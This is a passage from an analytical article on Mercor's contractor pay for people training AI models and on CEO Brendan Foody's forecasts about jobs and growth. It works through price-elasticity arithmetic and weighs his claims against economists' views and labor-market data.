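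Foody plans to expand Mercor's contractor base "by many orders of magnitude", according to Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026). An increase of three orders of magnitude, or a thousandfold, would turn 30,000 people into 30 million.

Pay for scarce skills is high. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, found recruiters offering up to $400 an hour to attorneys, $170 to specialists in condensed matter physics and up to $120 to software engineers. Data annotator ranked fourth on LinkedIn's list of the fastest-growing American jobs. But professional qualifications don't guarantee high pay. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* compared advertisements open to US residents on 4 December 2026. In law, medicine and finance, the median rate was $300 an hour at one platform, Surge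 AI, and $24 at another, Volga Partners.

### Pay cuts and projects that end

Mercor's best-documented pay cut affected people doing much simpler work. On 11 November 2025, the company told contractors that Musen, a project for Meta, was ending. It then offered them work on another project, Nova, at $16 an hour instead of $21, as Ngo (2025) reported in *World's youngest self-made billionaires face backlash over alleged pay cuts*. Two people who got the offer told Business Insider that the work looked similar.

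In its email to the contractors, Mercor promised steadier work and a higher limit on weekly hours, and presented the $16 rate as a way to offer "greater earning stability". More than 5,000 people worked on Musen at its peak, according to Briefly's *An AI startup powering Meta and OpenAI cut thousands of workers*. A Mercor spokesperson called the information "inaccurate" but would not say which details were wrong. Musen's contractors were tagging short videos, so the episode is weak evidence of how Mercor will treat lawyers or bankers.

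Nearly all the Mercor workers Dzieza interviewed, who included lawyers, screenwriters and designers, described rising demands, shorter time limits and falling pay as projects went on. A retail specialist's target time for one task fell from eight hours to three and a half. Software tracked a television producer's working time to the second, and he began working unpaid to keep up. Three class-action lawsuits accuse Mercor of wrongly treating such workers as independent contractors. Heidi Hagberg, a Mercor spokesperson, told Dzieza that the contracts are for projects that can "extend, pause, or end at any time". She said many complaints came from people who had expected something like a full-time job.

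The way laboratories buy data causes some of the stopping and starting. A laboratory that finds its model weak in chemistry orders a batch of tasks from chemists, then pauses to see whether the batch helped. It may then ask only for organic chemists, or switch to biology. So total spending on human teaching can rise while a particular chemist has no work.

One of Dzieza's interviewees, who has a master's degree in linguistics, had written rubrics steadily for a year. Late in 2025 he found it harder to write questions that the models got wrong, because they found the right papers however obscure the theory or Indigenous language was. His output fell from three or four rubrics a week to one at best. Everyone else on the project had the same difficulty, and the project ended. When the feature appeared, he had been out of work for five months. The openings he could find for teaching AI were for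 medical experts, human-resources managers and teachers, and he had no expertise in those fields. This is what the invented office would lead one to expect, though a single case can't show how common it is.

The economist Daron Acemoglu compared these workers to weavers, who were self-employed artisans until machines forced them into factories, where they worked longer hours for less pay. He told Dzieza that experts may need something like a union to stop companies from playing them off against one another. Confidentiality agreements make organizing difficult, since contractors often can't tell anyone what they have worked on.

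Others are glad of the work. One contractor told the Advisor Perspectives columnist that they would never earn as much again, and Dzieza met a playwright who earned $10,000 a month. Katie Williams, a 30-year-old video editor, had spent six months captioning and rating clips for Mercor. She said in a Wall Street Journal interview, quoted by Futurism, that she joked with friends about training AI to take her job someday. The Lowdown Blog's *The Newest Gig Economy* (2026) describes a benefit beyond the pay, which is that many people who train models discover that AI is less capable than its reputation, and this helps them work out where they might still fit.

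### Doubts about the forecast and Foody's stake in it

Millerd called the five-year forecast "pretty radical". A former consultant, he thought the sample task on Mercor's consulting test was the kind of work that firms give to new recruits. Senior consultants coach executives, develop new ideas for them and take the blame when a major decision goes wrong. He expects firms to automate junior work and serve more clients, and doubts that their best people will become "glorified gig workers". He also doubts that many people would want to train models, because many already find abstract office work hard to enjoy, and this job would take them further from anyone who uses the result. He admitted that he might just be "coping".

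Teachers of AI have to recognize good work, and many professionals learned to do so through the repetitive analysis that Foody wants to hand to agents. Today's experts can teach models for years, but if firms hire fewer juniors, as Millerd thinks they may, the next generation would need another way to become experts. Malone (2026), in *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs*, raises a related concern about the future of institutional knowledge.

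Foody profits from lasting demand for human teachers, but he also has inside knowledge of it. In March 2026 he wrote that many laboratories were increasing their budgets for RL environments tenfold that year and already spending more than $1 billion each. The laboratories' spending is better evidence than his opinion, because they would save money if models could learn without people. Meta's use of its own engineers also suggests that the need for teaching is real, whatever happens to Mercor.

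But orders placed in 2026 mostly reflect what laboratories need now. By late 2030 they will have had four more years to find cheaper methods, and their current spending gives them a strong reason to look. Foody's inside knowledge therefore supports his account of the present market much more than his five-year forecast, and he has an equally strong commercial interest in both.

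## Foody and the economists on jobs and growth

Foody accepts that AI will put people out of work, but he expects the losses to be short-term and the economy to grow much faster. His argument about individual occupations rests on sound economics, which also implies that some occupations could lose a large share of their jobs. His growth forecast has much weaker support. Few economists have responded to him directly. On AI's effect on employment more broadly, several see no mass unemployment so far but worry about young workers whose jobs overlap with what AI can do.

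In his interview with Roytburg in November 2025, Foody warned against a "Luddite mindset" that condemns higher productivity because of "short-term job losses". The Luddites were English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s to protect their livelihoods. Foody argued that every major technical revolution had ultimately made life better. His example was farming, which once employed about 75 percent of Americans and now employs about 1 percent, freeing people to do everything else.

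Farming supports his point about the long run, but that is little comfort to people in an affected occupation, because the farm jobs never came back. The decline was also slow. A fall from 75 to 1 percent over roughly two centuries is about 2 percent a year, and much of it could happen as farmers retired and their children took other work. If AI removed two-thirds of an occupation's jobs over ten years, the decline would be about 10 percent a year, and many people would have to change careers midway through their working lives. Foody did not say how long "short-term" is.

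### Why software may gain jobs and accounting may lose them

Price elasticity of demand measures how much the quantity people buy changes when the price changes. On Conversations with Tyler, Foody called it "the exact right thing to home in on" when thinking about which jobs AI will displace. If AI makes software engineers ten times as efficient, he said, there may be ten times as many of them, building a hundred times as much software. Accounting and customer support may be different, because the world may need only a limited amount of either.

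If AI makes each worker *A* times as productive and the price falls proportionally, to 1/*A* of its old level, then with a constant elasticity of demand *e*, customers buy *A*ᵉ times as much. Since each worker produces *A* times as much, the number of workers changes by a factor of *A*ᵉ ÷ *A*, or *A*ᵉ⁻¹.

Foody's software case requires an elasticity of 2. If the price falls to a tenth, customers buy 10² = 100 times as much, and the work takes ten times as many engineers. With an elasticity of 0.5, customers would buy only about 3.2 times as much, and employment would fall by about 68 percent. The table shows how many jobs there would be for every 100 today.

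| Elasticity | If productivity triples | If productivity rises tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (customers buy no more than before) | 33 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 58 | 32 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 1.5 | 173 | 316 |
| 2 | 300 | 1,000 |

A tripling fits Foody's forecasts better than a tenfold gain. If AI does two-thirds of the work and people do the rest at their old speed, each person can handle three times as much. A tenfold gain requires AI to do 90 percent of the work, more than he has predicted. Clara Shih, a former AI executive at Salesforce and Meta, believes some software work has already made a gain of about that size. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes a CBS newsletter about an October *60 Minutes* broadcast, she said that one to three people with AI agents can now build software that once took dozens. But she warned that many people could lose their jobs as a result, starting with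 entry-level workers. She and Foody agree about productivity, so their disagreement is about how much more software the world will buy.

In Foody's software case, customers buy a hundred times as much software at a tenth of the price, so the world would have to spend ten times what it spends on software today. That is hard to imagine within a few years, though less so over decades. Demand may respond strongly to the first price cuts and then more weakly, as customers run out of things they want built.

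Prices may also fall by less than productivity rises, since firms have to pay for the AI and may keep some of the savings as profit. If a tenfold productivity gain cuts the price only to a fifth of its old level and the elasticity is 2, customers buy 25 times as much software, and the number of engineers grows two and a half times instead of tenfold. With that price cut, employment holds steady only if the elasticity is about 1.4, rather than 1. The formula also assumes that every extra program takes some human work. If agents can build and maintain programs on their own, demand for software can grow enormously without creating jobs for engineers.

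Economists don't have good estimates of these elasticities, and Foody offered none. He thought demand was elastic for building new businesses and also for investing, though less so than for software. Cowen suggested demand for education was less elastic because nobody can use 27 hours of tutoring a day. Foody agreed some teaching jobs may shrink, but said AI can do only part of the personal side of teaching, and he hoped teachers would have smaller classes. Smaller classes would protect their jobs only if schools spent the savings from AI tutoring on teachers. He did not say in that exchange how elastic demand would be for law, medicine or consulting, though Mercor tests work from all three professions.

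### From Mercor's AI bill to double-digit growth

Mercor spends three times as much on inference (running AI models) as on salaries. In November 2026 Foody wrote that this spending "pays for itself" by making the staff better at their jobs. If the ratio holds as AI spreads through the economy, he continued, the next five years should bring "something closer to double-digit GDP growth", nearly three times the usual rate.

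Foody could mean growth per year or over the whole five years. Suppose the usual rate is 2.2 percent a year, which is close to the recent American average. The economy would then grow about 11 percent over five years, so a double-digit total would be normal. Growth of 10 percent a year would make the economy 61 percent larger after five years, but that is about four and a half times the usual rate. Three times the usual rate is 6.6 percent a year, or 38 percent over five years. Foody probably meant this, since 6.6 percent is "closer to" double digits.

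One firm's spending ratio can't establish any of these figures, because spending on inference is a cost. The economy gains only what the AI adds beyond the value of the chips, electricity and labor it uses, and two firms with the same ratio could gain very different amounts. Foody gave no figure for the gain at Mercor. Even a large gain might happen only once. If every company reached Mercor's ratio by 2031 and then stayed there, growth could speed up for five years and then return to normal.

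The ratio also leaves out Mercor's contractors, who receive about two-thirds of its revenue, according to 茄子's *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information. If Mercor spent three times as much on inference as on contractors and employees combined, it would spend more than twice its revenue on inference. The same summary reports that 91 percent of Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. Mercor's growth therefore reflects how much those developers are investing in AI, which is a poor measure of what AI does for a hospital or a retailer.

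Taken literally, the ratio would be bad for workers. Spending on AI from American suppliers can't exceed everything the country produces, so if it were three times total pay, pay could be at most a third of GDP, down from about half now. Even if the economy grew by 38 percent, a third of the new total would be about 8 percent less than workers receive today. Foody presumably did not intend this, but applying Mercor's ratio to the whole economy implies it.

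His automation forecast offers a better way to reach a similar growth rate. Suppose that knowledge workers' pay makes up 30 percent of GDP, an invented but plausible figure. If AI took over two-thirds of their work and they all found equally productive work elsewhere, the economy would gain labor worth 20 percent of GDP. Together with ordinary growth, the economy would grow about 34 percent over five years, or 6 percent a year, nearly three times the usual rate. But AI would have to take over the full two-thirds within five years and cost almost nothing to run, and every displaced worker would have to find a new job immediately. Foody has never given a date for the two-thirds, Mercor's AI costs more than its staff, and he expects short-term job losses.

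### Economists' responses

Cowen pressed Foody on which occupations might shrink, but that was a year before the growth claim, and Cowen gave no forecast of his own for total employment. Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, also discussed the future of the AI economy with Mercor, in a conversation the company published in October 2025. This too came before the growth claim, and Summers is not an independent critic because he advised Mercor on APEX. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) pointed to Mercor as a sign of fewer jobs in the short term, which Foody would not dispute, but it is the work of journalists, not economists.

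Other economists have taken positions on AI and jobs without responding to Foody. Acemoglu, who compared AI trainers to weavers, comes closest to holding the opposite view. He told Fortune (2026) that productivity projections depend on whether AGI (AI that can match people at most kinds of work) is near. He doubts that it is, because current models can't read a room or connect ideas from distant fields. Yet *Media Monitor* lists him among the economists who warn that unemployment could triple within a decade on the current course, which would mean a rise from 4 or 5 percent to between 12 and 15 percent.

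Low productivity gains and high unemployment can occur together. If AI handles a customer's call for $9 when a worker would cost $10, the worker may lose the job while the economy gains only $1. Foody expects large productivity gains and brief job losses, while Acemoglu worries that the gains could be small and the losses large.

David Autor, another MIT economist, is closer to Foody on employment. He argued in Amanpour & Co.'s *AI Could Actually Help Rebuild the Middle Class, Says MIT Economist* that the fear of general unemployment is misplaced. Mercor's *AI impact on jobs* cites a World Economic Forum projection that 170 million jobs will appear worldwide by 2030 and 92 million will disappear, though the projection also reflects causes other than AI, such as aging populations and the shift to clean energy. Mercor's account is more cautious than Foody's farming example. It adds that the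 people who lose jobs rarely get the new ones, so the net gain is a poor guide to any individual's risk.

Neil Thompson, director of the research group MIT FutureTech, emphasizes the difference between tasks and jobs in a conversation with Lorica (*AI Is Coming for Tasks Before It Comes for Jobs*, 2026). The elasticity formula ignores this difference because it treats an occupation as selling a single product. An accountant who no longer reconciles accounts might spend the time advising clients, and demand for advice may be much more elastic than demand for bookkeeping. Or the firm might give the advisory work to a few senior people and stop hiring juniors.

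Jason Furman, who chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers under President Obama, has considered that second outcome in his own field. He said that if he ran the council today and had to choose between 20 staff and current AI systems, he would "somewhat regretfully and sadly" choose the AI. The reaction was mostly negative, but Furman (2026) defended the view in *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last* and asked what it means for people who learn by doing that work. A president needs only so much economic advice, so the council resembles Foody's accounting example more than his software example.

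More than 200 economists, including 16 Nobel laureates, signed a statement called "We Must Act Now" in July 2026. It warns that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster (Lichtenberg, 2026, *'We are driving in the fog'*). Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford and Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia were among the organizers, and Acemoglu signed. The signatories share Foody's belief that the change could be enormous and bring major gains in living standards. But they see a risk of large-scale job displacement, and they want governments and companies to steer AI towards complementing workers. The statement contains no growth forecast, and Korinek said it was "extraordinarily difficult to anticipate what will happen next".

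### Employment so far

Brynjolfsson's Canaries Dashboard, which he runs with the research arm of the payroll company ADP, has some of the most detailed figures available. It tracks 4.6 million workers in more than 730 occupations in nearly real time. In July, it showed employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI shrinking by more than 4 percent a year, although the labor market as a whole looked calm. At 4 percent a year, nearly a fifth of those jobs would be gone in five years. Brynjolfsson said in August that there was "still no sign of economy-wide job destruction", according to Slashdot's *Stanford Economist Now Believes an AI Job Apocalypse Is Unlikely* (2026), which relays a Washington Post report. He does expect AI to affect entry-level jobs.

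Payroll records show who has a job but not why. Employers may be hiring fewer graduates because interest rates are high or because they hired too many people a few years ago, and both could affect technology firms especially strongly. Combining all the exposed occupations also hides the contrast that Foody predicts. If programming jobs were growing and customer support jobs were shrinking, the average could look much the same as if both were shrinking slowly.

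The result also depends on how researchers define exposure. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo Global Management, compared five measures. Two use records of what people do with Claude and with Microsoft's Copilot. The other three use experts' judgments of what AI could do, ChatGPT's ratings of its own usefulness, and mentions of AI skills in job advertisements. Slok found that the measures differ most on the jobs people most want to flag as at risk, such as telemarketers, tax preparers and writers. Telemarketing and tax preparation resemble the customer support and accounting work that Foody expects to do worst. Funds managed by Apollo's affiliates invested in Mercor in November, but Slok's comparison was written in July and was about research methods, not the company.

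Other evidence also points to a small effect so far. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*, quotes Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, as seeing no "significant impact of AI on the U.S. labor market". Mercor cites research by Anthropic that found no change in unemployment in the most exposed occupations, but tentative signs of slower hiring at ages 22 to 25. Slower hiring can leave an occupation's unemployment unchanged, because graduates who never got a first job in it may not be counted among its unemployed. Mercor also cites the Budget Lab at Yale, which found no discernible disruption to the mix of American occupations.

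Layoff announcements are more discouraging. By early October, American companies had cited AI more than any other reason for layoffs in 2026, according to CBS News' *60 Minutes Transcript*. But these are the employers' own explanations, and blaming AI may sound better to investors than admitting to weak sales. Layoff counts also exclude new hires. The dashboard figures and McCrory's assessment date from July, before agents' test scores jumped in the autumn, so they are little evidence of how employers are responding to the newest agents.
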